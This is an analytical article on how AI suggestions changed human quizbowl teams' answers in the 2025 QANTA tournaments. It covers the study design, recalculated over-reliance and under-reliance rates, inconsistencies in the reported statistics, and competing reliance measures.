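# How AI suggestions change human teams' answers in timed question-answering tasks

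## Quiz teams, time limits and AI suggestions

In AI-assisted question answering, people see answers from one or more AI systems before giving their own. Researchers study how often the AI answers change the human ones, and whether people can tell good AI answers from bad. The closest evidence on teams working against a clock comes from two tournaments of quizbowl, a team quiz game, that researchers at the University of Maryland and their collaborators ran in June 2025. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) analysed how 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI systems at those tournaments.

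One question in those tournaments asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine on the periodic table. The players conferred and correctly answered nitrogen, which has atomic number 7, between boron at 5 and fluorine at 9. Before being told whether they were right, they saw the answers of two AI systems they had picked as teammates, each with a confidence score and a short explanation. RodeRunner used the right method but made an arithmetic error and answered carbon with 93% confidence. Magicarp answered nitrogen with 87% confidence. The team kept nitrogen as its final answer and earned 10 points.

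A team's first answer is the one it gives before seeing any AI output. A suggestion is an answer from an AI system, and the final answer is the one the team commits to afterwards. In 2025, only the final answer counted toward the score. A team could keep its first answer, adopt a suggestion or give a new answer. One team would have rejected a correct answer if it had gone by the higher confidence score.

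### When a suggestion can help or harm

With a single AI system there are four cases, depending on whether the first answer and the suggestion are right.

| First answer | Suggestion | Possible effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | None, though the team may feel surer of itself |
| Right | Wrong | Harm, if the team switches |
| Wrong | Right | Help, if the team switches |
| Wrong | Wrong | No harm; help only if something in the AI's output leads the team to a new and correct answer |

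QANTA's *2025 Competition Results* (2025), from the Maryland project that organised the tournaments, includes two examples of AI systems misleading people. The answer to one bonus question was Luxembourg City. Teams that had discussed Luxembourg drifted towards the AI suggestions, which included Bonn and Brussels. The suggestions harmed these teams if they had settled on Luxembourg and not just mentioned it. The other question was about a Bruegel painting, and the answer was bowls. Players were considering pies, and the AI systems suggested pies and loaves of bread. The organisers write that the confident suggestions pushed teams further from the right answer. But a team that would have said pies lost no points by saying bread, since both answers were wrong.

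The mix of cases limits what advice can do for a team. Let *b* be the share of questions on which the team is wrong and the AI right, and *c* the share on which the team is right and the AI wrong. If the team switches to the AI's answer at rate *s* in the helpful case and at rate *m* in the harmful one, then, leaving aside any new answers,

change in accuracy = *b* × *s* − *c* × *m*.

Suppose that *b* is 30% and *c* is 10%. A team that always follows the AI gains 20 percentage points. A team that switches on 90% of the helpful occasions and 20% of the harmful ones gains 27 − 2 = 25 points, and a team with perfect judgment gains 30. A large rise in a team's score is therefore not enough to show that the team judged the suggestions well, because always following the AI can also produce one.

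A second AI system complicates the effect of suggestions, because one may be right and the other wrong. On the nitrogen question, the team already had the right answer, so RodeRunner's suggestion could only mislead it, while Magicarp's gave it a reason to keep its answer. On other questions, one system can repeat the team's mistake while the other gives the correct answer.

### Which comes first, the suggestion or the human answer

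An experimenter can show people the suggestion along with the question, or hold it back until they have answered.

Showing the suggestion at once is closer to how people use AI in everyday life. The experimenter can measure how often final answers match the AI's. They can also measure how much the suggestions change accuracy on average by giving other people the same questions without AI. But they can't tell which of the four cases a given decision belongs to. If the players had seen "nitrogen" from the start and then answered "nitrogen", they might have already known it or copied the AI.

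Holding the suggestion back solves that problem, since the experimenter has an answer from before and an answer from after. This order has its ancestry in psychology, in what researchers on advice call the judge-adviser system. One person, the judge, has to decide; another, the adviser, can only recommend. Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley, in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (1995), compared judges who made a choice before they received advice with judges who received it beforehand. In many later experiments the judge estimates a number, sees the adviser's estimate and then gives a final one. Psychologists summarise the adviser's influence as

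weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

A judge who first dates an event to 1900, hears 1920 from an adviser and settles on 1905 has moved a quarter of the way towards the advice, giving it a weight of 0.25. This measure does not work for quiz answers such as nitrogen and carbon, which have no midpoint. Experimenters instead count how often teams switch answers. This misses smaller effects, because a team that keeps its answer but begins to doubt it is counted the same as a team that ignored the AI.

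Gor and colleagues argue that the human-first order they chose for the 2025 bonus questions isolates the causal effect of the AI on the team's decision. This claim is a little too strong, because the players also got a second round of discussion, in which some teams might have changed their minds without any AI. To separate the two effects, the organisers would have needed some teams to reconsider their answers without seeing suggestions, but every team saw them on the 2025 bonuses.

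The first answer may also be a poor record of what the players knew. It earned no points, so a team could be careless with it, which would make the AI look more useful than it was. On the other hand, people who have just agreed on an answer may be reluctant to drop it. The first answer was also a consensus answer, so if one player had the right idea and the others talked that player out of it, Gor and colleagues counted the team as wrong.

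The organisers changed the incentives for the following year. Under QANTA's *Human Rules* (2026), a team that commits to its own answer without looking at the AI output earns 10 points if it is right, and a team that looks first earns only 5. Apart from a single point for abstaining when nobody has the answer, looking raises a team's expected score only if it more than doubles the team's probability of being right. A team that is more than half sure therefore never gains by looking. These rules give players a reason to take their own answer seriously, and players' choices show when they want advice. But the confident teams, which are the ones that interest anybody studying stubbornness, will often never see a suggestion.

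### How quizbowl works

In quizbowl, a moderator reads questions aloud to two teams. A standard game has 20 cycles, and each begins with a tossup, a question that any player on either team may interrupt to answer alone. The clues run from hard to easy. In an example from *Can AI and People Play Nice?* (Carroll, 2026), a tossup on *King Lear* might open with a clue about a minor character and end by asking for the Shakespeare play about an aging king. Contestants on television's *Jeopardy!* must wait until the host has read the whole clue, but quizbowl players can buzz at any point, so a good player needs to come up with the answer early and judge how far to trust it.

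The rules of the Academic Competition Federation, ACF (2024), are a common standard for university play. A player who buzzes has five seconds to answer and may not confer with teammates. A correct answer earns 10 points. The first team to interrupt with a wrong answer loses 5 points and cannot buzz again on that question, while its opponents hear the rest and may answer without risk of a penalty. If *p* is the player's chance of being right, a buzz is worth on average

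10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 15*p* − 5 points,

which is positive once *p* passes one third. QANTA gives players roughly the same threshold. It is only a starting point, because a correct tossup also brings a bonus and a wrong one leaves the opponents free to wait for easier clues.

In the 2025 tournaments, AI teammates could also buzz. A team that allowed this was delegating, because the AI answered on the team's behalf before the players had seen the answer. Players who stopped trusting a system could mute it, which prevented it from answering tossups but left its suggestions available later.

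The team that answers the tossup correctly receives the bonus, a question in three parts worth 10 points each. Its members may talk to one another, and the opposing team cannot answer. In 2025, teams of at most three humans with two AI systems saw suggestions during the bonus and decided whether to adopt them. There is no penalty for a wrong answer, so a team without any idea of its own has good reason to take whatever the AI offers, and doing so is weak evidence that it trusts the AI.

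### Where the time pressure comes from

Time can run short in several ways, and they push people towards different behaviour.

The simplest time limit applies to each question separately. ACF gives a team five seconds to answer after the moderator finishes reading a bonus part, and the moderator must ask for an answer after four. Online, the team has eight seconds, and the moderator must ask after six. PACE's *Concise Rules of Tossup/Bonus Quizbowl* also give five seconds as the general practice. Unused seconds do not carry over to the next part, so a team may as well use all of its time to examine a suggestion.

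When many questions share one time limit, as in games played with a running clock under National Academic Quiz Tournaments (NAQT) rules, a long argument over one suggestion leaves less time for later questions. It can then make sense to accept the suggestion quickly, even if checking it would have improved the answer.

A player who waits on a tossup will hear easier clues, but the other team may buzz first, so nobody knows in advance how much time there is. This time pressure affects the decision to buzz and, in 2025, the decision to let an AI buzz. It doesn't affect the bonus, because the opponents can only listen.

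Gor and colleagues do not report how long the 2025 teams had to weigh the AI suggestions. QANTA (2025) told the builders of AI systems that teams would answer each bonus part "in a set amount of time", but gave no number. It told players in *2025 human teams* (2025) that play would mostly follow ACF rules, with exceptions in a separate document. Boyd-Graber Ying (2025) repeated this in *June 14 Human-AI Trivia Competition at the University of Maryland*, four days before the first tournament. ACF's default would give teams five seconds in person and eight online. But ordinary quizbowl has no stage at which a team reads AI output and answers a second time, so the default does not show how long that stage lasted or whether it had a limit. Under the 2026 rules, once the AI answers appear, the captain has five seconds to discuss them with the team and must then begin the final answer or abstain,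 but applying that figure to 2025 would be a guess.

QANTA rounds were expected to last about 45 minutes each, longer than usual because every bonus needed responses from both humans and computers. With 20 cycles in a round, that averages about 135 seconds for a tossup and up to three bonus parts, with a first and a final answer for each part. Gor and colleagues mention four rounds in a session of about two hours, or some 90 seconds a cycle. Both averages leave little time for debate, although a team could have spent far longer on a hard part than on an easy one.

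If the organisers applied the ACF defaults, online teams had three more seconds for each part than in-person teams. Gor and colleagues found no significant difference between the two tournaments in bonus accuracy or in how often teams switched answers. This is hardly a test of how time limits affect teams' answers, because there were only nine teams in all, each event had different players, and the time limits are unconfirmed.

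## How suggestions changed answers in the 2025 quizbowl tournaments

The in-person tournament took place at the University of Maryland on June 14, 2025, and the online one a week later over Zoom. Gor and colleagues counted 1,440 decisions, one for each bonus part, by nine teams in 24 games. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers, given after they had seen suggestions from their two AI teammates, were right 81.7% of the time. The share of that rise caused by the AI depends on the players, the questions and whatever else happened between the two answers.

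### The players, the AI systems and the questions

The 23 players had between one and more than seven years of competitive experience, 3.2 on average, and several had appeared on national game shows. The top three teams in each tournament won $150, $100 and $50. QANTA's published results list only one player for one of these teams, so not every first answer came out of a discussion. Three prize-winners' names match those of a co-author of the paper and two of its question writers. The organisers may well have kept these players away from questions they knew. If not, the first answers were better than they should have been, and the AI had less room to help.

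The AI teammates came from a four-week open competition held before the tournaments. Developers entered about 60 agents for tossups and 25 for bonuses. The organisers tested them on 80 questions of each type, paired each developer's best tossup and bonus agents, and chose the top eight pairs, taking variety of design into account. Gor and colleagues report 16 agents, with accuracy ranging from 30% to 80%. Since their specifications describe eight pairs, all the bonus suggestions may have come from only eight agents.

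The simplest bonus agents sent each question to one language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek V3, and passed on its output. The most elaborate agents used four models. In one, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku produced a candidate answer, GPT-4o-mini scored it, GPT-4.1-mini set the confidence figure and Cohere's Command-R wrote the explanation. According to the specifications, only tossup agents used the larger GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All of these models are far weaker than the leading ones of late 2026.

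The games drew on 420 different bonus parts, so on average three or four teams faced each one. QANTA (2025) asked writers for hard questions on themes that computers handle poorly, such as music and Canadian history, and gave them software with a built-in AI for finding wordings that lead computers to wrong answers. One music question described rhythms and themes from several works by Clara Schumann, and AI systems confidently named Franz Liszt or Frédéric Chopin. For the bonuses, the writers also aimed for questions that neither people nor AI systems would find easy alone, but on which each could fill the other's gaps. Gor and colleagues expected people to have trouble with precise facts and links between fields, and AI systems with cultural knowledge and indirect references.

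Although the bonus questions were meant to stump computers, they favoured the AI systems. On 45% of the questions, the AI systems' average accuracy was more than 20 percentage points above the human average. Humans had a lead of that size on only 11%. Another 18% were hard for both, with human and AI accuracy each below 40%, and the remaining 26% were roughly balanced. Suggestions therefore had more chances to help than to harm. Even a team with poor judgment would have gained a lot from following the AI on these questions.

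### From the first answer to the final one

At least one of a team's two AI systems had the right answer on 77.6% of the bonus parts. Including the players' first answers raises this only to 81.2%. On 38.4% of the parts, the players' first answer was wrong and at least one AI suggestion was right.

Gor and colleagues report that teams adopted correct AI answers 94.4% of the time and kept their own correct answers 98.0% of the time. They don't say which decisions each percentage covers. If the first covers the parts where only the AI was right and the second covers the parts where the players were right, the 39-percentage-point rise breaks down roughly as follows.

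| First answer and suggestions | What the team did | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Players wrong, at least one AI right | Adopted the right answer | +36 |
| Players right | Gave up the right answer | −1 |
| Nobody right | Found the right answer anyway | +4 |

Almost all of the rise came from teams adopting a correct answer that an AI system had suggested. On 50.7% of the parts, the players had no first answer or were not confident in it, and in those cases they adopted an AI answer 96.3% of the time. The AI was right in 73.4% of these cases. One team liked to say "AI, take the wheel" when it adopted a suggestion, after the Carrie Underwood song "Jesus, Take the Wheel". Gor and colleagues took their paper's title from the team's phrase.

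Only 7.7% of final answers differed from both suggestions. The other 92.3% include answers that teams already had before seeing the AI suggestions, such as when a team had nitrogen from the start and an AI system also suggested nitrogen. The share of answers that teams adopted from the AI was lower, ranging from 28% to 86%.

When teams gave an answer that neither system had suggested, they were usually right. Both suggestions were wrong on 22.4% of the parts, so at most 77.6% of final answers could have matched a right suggestion. Since 81.7% of final answers were right, at least 4.1% were right when both systems were wrong, which is more than half of the 7.7% that matched neither suggestion. According to Maryland Today's *Humans and AI Join Forces*, the researchers had expected players to rely too much on the AI and were surprised by how often skilled players trusted their own knowledge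 over a conflicting suggestion and turned out to be right.

In the same figures, the team's final answer matched one of the systems' suggestions on at least 65% of the parts where both suggestions were wrong. Most of these matches probably did no harm, because the players seldom had a right answer to give up.

### Right answers that nobody gave at first

Gor and colleagues give a figure of 5.5% for how often teams ended up right although the players and both AI systems had started out wrong. They don't make clear whether this is 5.5% of all decisions (about 79) or 5.5% of the decisions on which all of them were wrong at first (about 15). The table above implies about 50, which matches neither. A team could arrive at such an answer in several ways.

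One way a team can reach a right answer that neither AI system guessed is for a player to read the explanations carefully and find it there. A system may guess one name while its explanation mentions the right one, which is more plausible when different models write the guess and the explanation. Gor and colleagues therefore recorded, for each part, whether either guess was right and whether the right answer appeared anywhere in either system's output, including the explanations.

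An explanation can also give players a method for finding the answer. Suppose the players had no answer to the question about the element midway between boron and fluorine, and both AI systems suggested carbon. A player who followed the method in RodeRunner's explanation but did the arithmetic correctly would still get nitrogen.

In other cases the AI output may matter less. A wrong suggestion might remind a player of the correct answer, or a player might persuade teammates to accept a correct idea they had first rejected. A player might also remember the answer a few seconds late, as they would have without any AI.

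Grading errors could also produce some of these cases. Human judges checked whether answers were correct, but for the AI answers Gor and colleagues used PEDANTS, a program that decides whether two answers are equivalent. If PEDANTS rejected an acceptable AI answer and the team then adopted it, the data would wrongly show the team finding the correct answer on its own.

### Counts that do not agree

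The figure of 42.8% for first answers is less certain than it looks. In their text, Gor and colleagues put the players' unaided accuracy at "slightly more than a third". Their significance test fits the text better than the 42.8%. They used McNemar's test, which compares the number of answers that went from wrong to right, *g*, with the number that went from right to wrong, *l*:

test statistic = (*g* − *l*)² / (*g* + *l*).

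This statistic can't be larger than the net gain, *g* − *l*. A rise from 42.8% to 81.7% over 1,440 decisions is a net gain of 560 answers, but the reported statistic is 671.68. That would require a net gain of at least 672 answers, or about 47 percentage points instead of 39. At most 35% of first answers would then have been right.

Alternatively, the test may have covered more than 1,440 decisions. In their error analysis, Gor and colleagues count 998 wrong first answers and 666 right ones, or 1,664 in all. The figure of 1,440 equals 24 games times 20 bonuses times three parts, so it would require a team to earn a bonus in every cycle of every game. That would take 480 correctly answered tossups, but the paper records only 387 tossup responses. It also lists only about 450 decisions in which a team changed its answer, fewer than the net gain of 560, perhaps because filling in a blank did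 not count as a change.

The rise in accuracy was still large, but these problems make its exact size uncertain by several points. Gor and colleagues have released the questions, the first and final answers, the AI output and their analysis scripts, so other researchers can redo the count.

### Whether the AI caused the rise

Gor and colleagues accept that their data cannot show which features of a suggestion, such as its confidence score or explanation, led teams to adopt it. But the second round of discussion also casts doubt on their claim to have isolated the AI's overall effect. The comparison of first and final answers adds two things together:

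rise in accuracy = (final accuracy with AI − final accuracy without AI) + (final accuracy without AI − first accuracy).

The effect of the AI is the difference between teams' final accuracy with suggestions and what their final accuracy would have been without them. The rest of their improvement is what they would have gained by discussing the question again on their own. Every team saw the suggestions, so the final accuracy without AI is unknown.

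If a second discussion tends to improve answers, the lack of a comparison with teams that conferred again without AI suggestions makes the AI look more helpful than it was. A second discussion is very unlikely to explain the whole rise, because players who had just conferred would have had to nearly double their accuracy with no new information. It could plausibly explain part of the rise. If a second discussion alone had brought accuracy up to 50%, the AI's effect would be about 32 percentage points.

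First answers earned no points, so teams may have put little effort into them, which would push the estimate in the same direction. Any answer the players could have found with a little more work appears as a gain from the AI. The high share of missing or unsure first answers is consistent with low effort, but hard questions would also produce it.

Careless first answers also hide some of the harm done by wrong suggestions. Suppose a team could have worked out the right answer but left its first answer blank, then adopted a wrong suggestion. This would not count as giving up a right answer, because the team never recorded one. Such cases may partly explain why teams gave up right answers at a low rate, 1.7% by Gor and colleagues' measure.

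Other features of the design could make the AI look less helpful than it was. Players were reluctant to drop a first answer, but this can't have mattered much, because teams adopted 94.4% of correct AI answers and adopting the rest would have added only about two points. Earlier suggestions may also have helped with later first answers. The three parts of a bonus share a theme, and players had read two explanations about the first part by the time they answered the second. If these explanations contained useful facts, players had some AI help with their later first answers.

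If the first answers really were right 42.8% of the time, 39 points is more likely to overestimate than underestimate what the AI added. Second thoughts and lack of effort could have affected the half of the parts on which players had no firm answer, which is also where the AI had the most to add.

A randomised control group would isolate the effect of the suggestions. On every part, the team would give a first answer, and the software would then randomly show or withhold the suggestions. Either way, the players would get the same amount of time to talk again and would give a final answer for the same number of points. The researchers would compare final answers between the two conditions. Poor effort on the first answer would no longer distort the result, because players in both conditions would have the same reason to get the final answer right. The tournaments were big enough for this.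 With suggestions on a random half of 1,440 parts, the standard error of the difference would be roughly 2.5 percentage points, or somewhat more because the same teams and questions recur.

That design would still not measure the effect of expecting help, which may lead players to prepare or concentrate less than they would if they knew they were on their own. For that, the organisers would need some rounds in which teams knew from the start that they would see no suggestions and gave a single, scored answer, as in ordinary quizbowl. When they recruited developers, the organisers at QANTA said they wanted to measure how much an AI system improves on what the human would do alone, and rounds without AI would come closest to providing that baseline.

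### What the 2026 competition adds

QANTA (2026) scheduled a second pair of tournaments for June 27 and 28, 2026, with images in some questions. No results for the human teams appear to have come out by early December.

The new rules fix only some of the problems with the 2025 design. Players now have two seconds to write down individual answers before they confer, which should stop the first speaker from swaying the others, but QANTA doesn't require or collect these notes. First answers can now earn points, but players who already intend to look at the AI output still have little reason to work on a first answer. Teams also choose when to look, and they will tend to look on the parts they find hard, so comparing the parts where they looked with the parts where they didn't would mix up the effect of the AI with the difficulty of the parts.

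The 2026 leaderboard for AI systems compares accuracy with and without AI help, but GPT-4o-mini plays the human's role and no people take part (QANTA, 2026). The gain is GPT-4o-mini's accuracy when it can use another system's answer, confidence score and explanation, minus its accuracy alone. *Task-Specific Multimodal Question Answering Agents via Confidence Calibration and Incremental Reasoning* (Das and Provath, 2026) reports a gain of 16.4 points for its bonus system, built on GPT-4.1. The leaderboard lists that system's adoption rate as 33.8%. The paper defines adoption as the rate at which the human captain accepted the AI's recommendation, but according to the leaderboard's manual, GPT-4o-mini accepts or rejects the answers. The 33.8% therefore doesn't show that people had become more sceptical since 2025.

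## Over-reliance and under-reliance: what the rates count

A team over-relies on an AI system when it gives up a right answer because the system disagrees, and under-relies when it keeps a wrong answer although the system has the right one. Gor and colleagues put the 2025 teams' over-reliance at 1.7% and their under-reliance at 3.9%, and conclude that the teams were sometimes too cautious about AI. Each percentage is the number of errors divided by the number of chances to make one, and the gap between the two rates depends heavily on what counts as a chance.

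### The two definitions

Gor and colleagues define both rates as conditional probabilities. The vertical bar means "given that":

under-reliance = P(team keeps its first answer | first answer wrong, right answer somewhere in the AI output)

over-reliance = P(team changes its first answer | first answer right, at least one AI suggestion wrong).

Suppose a question asks which element is midway between boron and fluorine. The correct answer is nitrogen. If a team first answered carbon and kept it after Magicarp suggested nitrogen, that would be under-reliance. If the team first answered nitrogen and switched to RodeRunner's answer, carbon, that would be over-reliance.

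For under-reliance, the right answer may appear anywhere in the AI output, even in the explanation for a wrong suggestion, whereas over-reliance depends only on the suggestions. A team that drops nitrogen for a new idea of its own also counts as over-relying, although it took nothing from the AI. If a team drops carbon for a different wrong answer when one of its AI systems had suggested nitrogen, it makes neither error. It was willing to rely on AI but picked the wrong system.

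The Bruegel question, one of QANTA's examples of AI systems misleading people, also counts as neither over-reliance nor under-reliance, because the players had no right answer to give up and apparently none of the suggestions was right.

### From percentages to counts

Gor and colleagues break the two rates down by the team's confidence and by whether an AI system agreed with the team. They publish a percentage and a number of cases for each group, and the error counts below are calculated by multiplying those two figures.

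| First answer | Situation | Cases | Errors | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | All | 998 | 39 | 3.9% |
| Wrong | Team unsure | 820 | 9 | 1.1% |
| Wrong | Team confident | 178 | 30 | 16.9% |
| Wrong | Team confident, neither AI agreed with it | 157 | 13 | 8.3% |
| Right | All | 666 | 11 | 1.7% |
| Right | Team confident | 632 | 8 | 1.3% |
| Right | Neither AI agreed with the team | 62 | 8 | 12.9% |
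| Right | Team confident, neither AI agreed with it | 56 | 5 | 8.9% |

Most cases in both totals were easy. Of the 998 wrong first answers, 820 came from unsure teams, a group that seems to include teams with no answer to defend. Of the 666 right first answers, at least one AI system supported 604. Few teams in either position would be tempted to make the error being counted, so both overall rates are low.

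The confidence ratings are a weak point. One of the paper's authors, who knew trivia tournaments well, judged the teams' confidence from video recordings, and Gor and colleagues report no second rater. If the rater also heard the discussion that followed the suggestions, a team may have seemed more confident because it stuck to its answer.

### Which cases belong in the denominator

The 998 and the 666 add up to the 1,664 decisions that conflict with the reported total of 1,440. The result of McNemar's test suggests that 1,664 is the number Gor and colleagues actually analysed. If the 11 over-reliance errors were the only answers that went from right to wrong, the published statistic of 671.68 requires 704 that went from wrong to right:

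(704 − 11)² / (704 + 11) = 671.68.

Adding 704 to the 666 right first answers and subtracting 11 gives 1,359 right final answers. That is 81.7% of 1,664, which matches the final accuracy that Gor and colleagues report. By this count, 40.0% of first answers were right instead of 42.8%, and accuracy rose by almost 42 percentage points instead of 39.

The source of the extra 224 decisions is unclear. The records may cover additional games, or they may list some decisions twice, in which case they may also list some errors twice.

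If 1,664 is the total, then 998 is the number of all wrong first answers and 666 is the number of all right ones. Under the definitions, both counts should be smaller, because under-reliance should cover only wrong first answers for which the AI output offered a right one, and over-reliance only right first answers for which it offered a wrong one.

The breakdown confirms this for over-reliance. The two AI systems agreed with each other in 421 of the 666 cases. They can have agreed on a wrong answer in at most 62 of those, because there were only 62 cases in which neither system gave the team's answer. In the other 359 or more, both systems gave the same right answer as the team, so there was no wrong suggestion to follow. That leaves 245 to 307 cases that fit the definition, and the 11 errors among them give a rate of 3.6% to 4.5%.

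The correction for under-reliance is less exact. Based on the published shares of questions that the players or an AI system answered correctly, roughly 640 to 690 of the 998 wrong first answers came with at least one correct suggestion. Dividing the 39 errors by that number gives a rate of about 6%, which is consistent with the paper's finding that teams adopted correct AI answers 94.4% of the time. Including cases where the correct answer appeared only in an explanation would enlarge the denominator and lower the rate slightly.

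| | Errors | Published rate | Rate under the paper's own definition (recalculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-reliance | 39 | 3.9% | about 6% |
| Over-reliance | 11 | 1.7% | 3.6% to 4.5% |

Under-reliance is more than twice as common as over-reliance in the published rates. The recalculated rates are much closer, differing by 1 to 2.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.5 points if every decision is treated as independent. The decisions are not independent, because the same nine teams made them, so the true uncertainty is larger.

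### Whether under-reliance is the larger problem

At 10 points for each bonus part, the teams lost 390 points to 39 errors of under-reliance and 110 points to 11 errors of over-reliance. But the teams were wrong while an AI was right more than twice as often as they were right while an AI was wrong, so a team with no bias in either direction would also have made more errors of under-reliance.

Whether experts are too stubborn is a separate question that requires comparing teams under similar pressure. Among confident teams without AI support, those that were wrong kept their answer when they should have changed it in 8.3% of 157 cases, and those that were right gave theirs up in 8.9% of 56. The 16.9% for confident teams that were wrong and the 12.9% for right teams that neither AI backed can't be compared directly, because the first group is limited to confident teams and the second to teams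 without AI support.

Those two rates are nearly the same, but the first is probably too low because some of the 157 cases must have included no correct suggestion. If such cases were as common here as among wrong first answers in general, the first rate would be 12% or 13%. The second rate is based on five errors, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 19%. Given these data, the experts may be somewhat too stubborn, somewhat too easily swayed, or neither.

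Much of the overall excess of under-reliance comes from an unusual situation in which one AI system repeated the team's wrong answer, so the team was siding with one AI against another. This happened in 20 of the 39 errors.

Gor and colleagues also report that strong teams such as Team 8 under-relied, weak teams such as Team 4 over-relied, and middling teams struck the best balance. Eleven over-reliance errors among nine teams are too few to support such a ranking. A weak team is seldom right at first, so its over-reliance rate has a small denominator, and one or two decisions can change it a lot. The same is true of a strong team's under-reliance rate.

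By the recalculated totals, over-reliance and under-reliance together account for only 50 of the teams' 305 wrong final answers. Without those 50 errors, the teams' accuracy would have been 84.7% instead of 81.7%. On the other 255, either there was no right answer on offer or the team changed its answer and still chose wrongly. Gor and colleagues recommend that designers concentrate on under-reliance, for example by pointing out when a confident AI is working in a field where the user tends to struggle. In 2025 this could have added at most 39 right answers, or 2.3 percentage points, and fewer if teams had lost other right answers by trusting the AI too much.

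### Differences between the two versions of the paper

The rates of 3.9% and 1.7% come from a May 2026 preprint. The version Gor and colleagues published in conference proceedings that July has slightly different figures throughout.

| Figure | Proceedings | Preprint |
|---|---|---|
| First answers right | 42.6% | 42.8% |
| Final answers right | 81.4% (81.3% in the text) | 81.7% |
| Under-reliance | 3.7% | 3.9% |
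| Over-reliance | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Under-reliance when one AI repeats the team's wrong answer | 57.6% in one place, 60.7% in others | 64.5% |
| Discernment after teams had gained experience | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| McNemar's statistic | 633.48 | 671.68 |

Most of the differences between the preprint and the proceedings version are small, and the two versions probably use slightly different sets of records. The test statistic in the proceedings is consistent with 660 gains and 9 losses, compared with 704 and 11 in the preprint.

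A more important difference is that the proceedings version also reports that teams rejected misleading AI advice 88% of the time, which the preprint does not. That means they accepted 12% of it, eight times the over-reliance rate of 1.5% in the same version. The two figures can both be correct only if they have different denominators. Gor and colleagues do not explain the 88%, but it is close to the 87.1% of the time that, as the preprint's breakdown implies, teams kept a correct answer when neither AI backed it.

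### Rival measures of the same decisions

Other researchers would have reported very different rates for these tournaments. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI when they should, and found three competing ways of classifying a decision.

Ten of the experiments used what the review calls the traditional view, which ignores a person's first answer. It counts anyone who ends up agreeing with wrong advice as over-relying, even if they had the same wrong answer before seeing the advice. By that standard, the quizbowl teams over-relied on at least 65% of the parts where both suggestions were wrong, although their published rate is 1.7%. The higher figure mostly reflects hard questions that neither the players nor the AI systems could answer.

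Another ten experiments followed Max Schemmer and colleagues, who in 2023 proposed two measures that do take the first answer into account:

relative AI reliance = (first answer wrong, AI right, final answer right) / (first answer wrong, AI right)

relative self-reliance = (first answer right, AI wrong, final answer right) / (first answer right, AI wrong).

Each bracket stands for a number of cases. Gor and colleagues based their definitions on this work. With one AI system and a yes-or-no question, relative AI reliance is 100% minus under-reliance, and relative self-reliance is 100% minus over-reliance. With two AI systems, the first relation no longer holds. A team that switches from its own wrong answer to the incorrect AI's suggestion has not under-relied, but it lowers relative AI reliance because its final answer is still wrong.

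The two remaining experiments in the review used a scheme from Federico Cabitza and colleagues, who ask whether the AI's influence helped or harmed. They call it "beneficial over-reliance" when a person who is initially wrong adopts a correct suggestion. Schemmer's group calls the same decision correct AI reliance. Readers comparing over-reliance across studies therefore need to check each study's definition.

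The choice of measure can also decide whether an experiment finds an effect. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) asked 52 people recruited online to diagnose an invented bone disease in pictures of virtual creatures. They judged 40 pictures alone, then again in a different order with advice from an AI system, which was right on 28. Johnson told some participants that the disease was life-threatening and that they could lose a larger bonus for mistakes.

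Johnson used the traditional measure of over-reliance, the share of wrong final diagnoses among the cases where the AI was wrong. By that measure, higher stakes significantly increased over-reliance. Median relative self-reliance also fell, from 0.42 to 0.33, but the difference just missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.054). The estimated effect size was the same for both measures.

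A relative self-reliance of 0.42, taken at face value, means people gave up most of their right answers when the AI disagreed, whereas the quizbowl teams gave up about 4%. Part of this difference comes from how the experiments were designed. Johnson's participants gave their first answers in a separate round, and in pilot studies people did not notice that the pictures were repeated. With only two possible diagnoses, someone guessing at random in both rounds would reverse half of their right answers without any influence from the AI. The quizbowl teams gave their first answer just before seeing the suggestions, and they had years of practice at the game. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 tested novices.

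### How much reliance is the right amount

All these rates depend on how a decision turned out. Weight of advice, the measure for numerical estimates, records only how far a person moved towards the adviser, so it needs a separate standard for how far the person should have moved. Suppose a person dates an event to 1900, an adviser says 1920, and the event took place in 1910. Moving halfway, a weight of 0.5, gives the correct date, while ignoring the advice or copying it gives an error of ten years.

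Nobody knows the true date in advance, but a judge may know how accurate each party tends to be. If their errors are independent and neither tends to guess too early or too late, the best weight on average is

best weight = (judge's error variance) / (judge's error variance + adviser's error variance).

An adviser whose errors are typically half the size of the judge's has a quarter of the variance, so the best weight for its advice is 0.8. A judge who uses that weight will still do worse on some questions than if they had ignored the advice.

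Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, apply the same reasoning to choices between a person's answer and an AI's. They start from a contradiction in earlier studies. People with AI help often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they rely on it too little. Yet most of their individual errors are cases of accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they rely on it too much.

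To resolve this, Guo and colleagues separate how often people follow the AI from how well they choose the occasions. They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI. They then compare four scores:

- *R*₀ is the score from always using the person's answer or always using the AI's, whichever is better.
- *R* is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and always picks the answer more likely to be right.
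- *B* is the score that people actually achieved.
- *R*ₘ is the best score possible for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as they did.

From these they calculate two losses:

reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ₘ) / (*R* − *R*₀)

discrimination loss = (*R*ₘ − *B*) / (*R* − *R*₀).

Suppose a team and an AI system disagree on 100 questions, and one of them is right each time. The AI is right on 50 of the 60 science questions, and the team is right on 30 of the 40 popular culture questions. The team knows each question's subject but has no other clue about which of them is right. Always following the AI gives 60 right answers. Following it only on science gives 80, which is the best the team can expect with that information.

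Team A follows the AI on 48 science questions and 12 about popular culture. Team B follows it on all 60 science questions and 20 about popular culture. Their expected results are as follows.

| | Follows the AI | Right answers | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 60 | 80 | 83% | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| Team A | 60 | 66 | 72% | 58% | 0 | 0.7 |
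| Team B | 80 | 70 | 92% | 38% | 0.5 | 0 |

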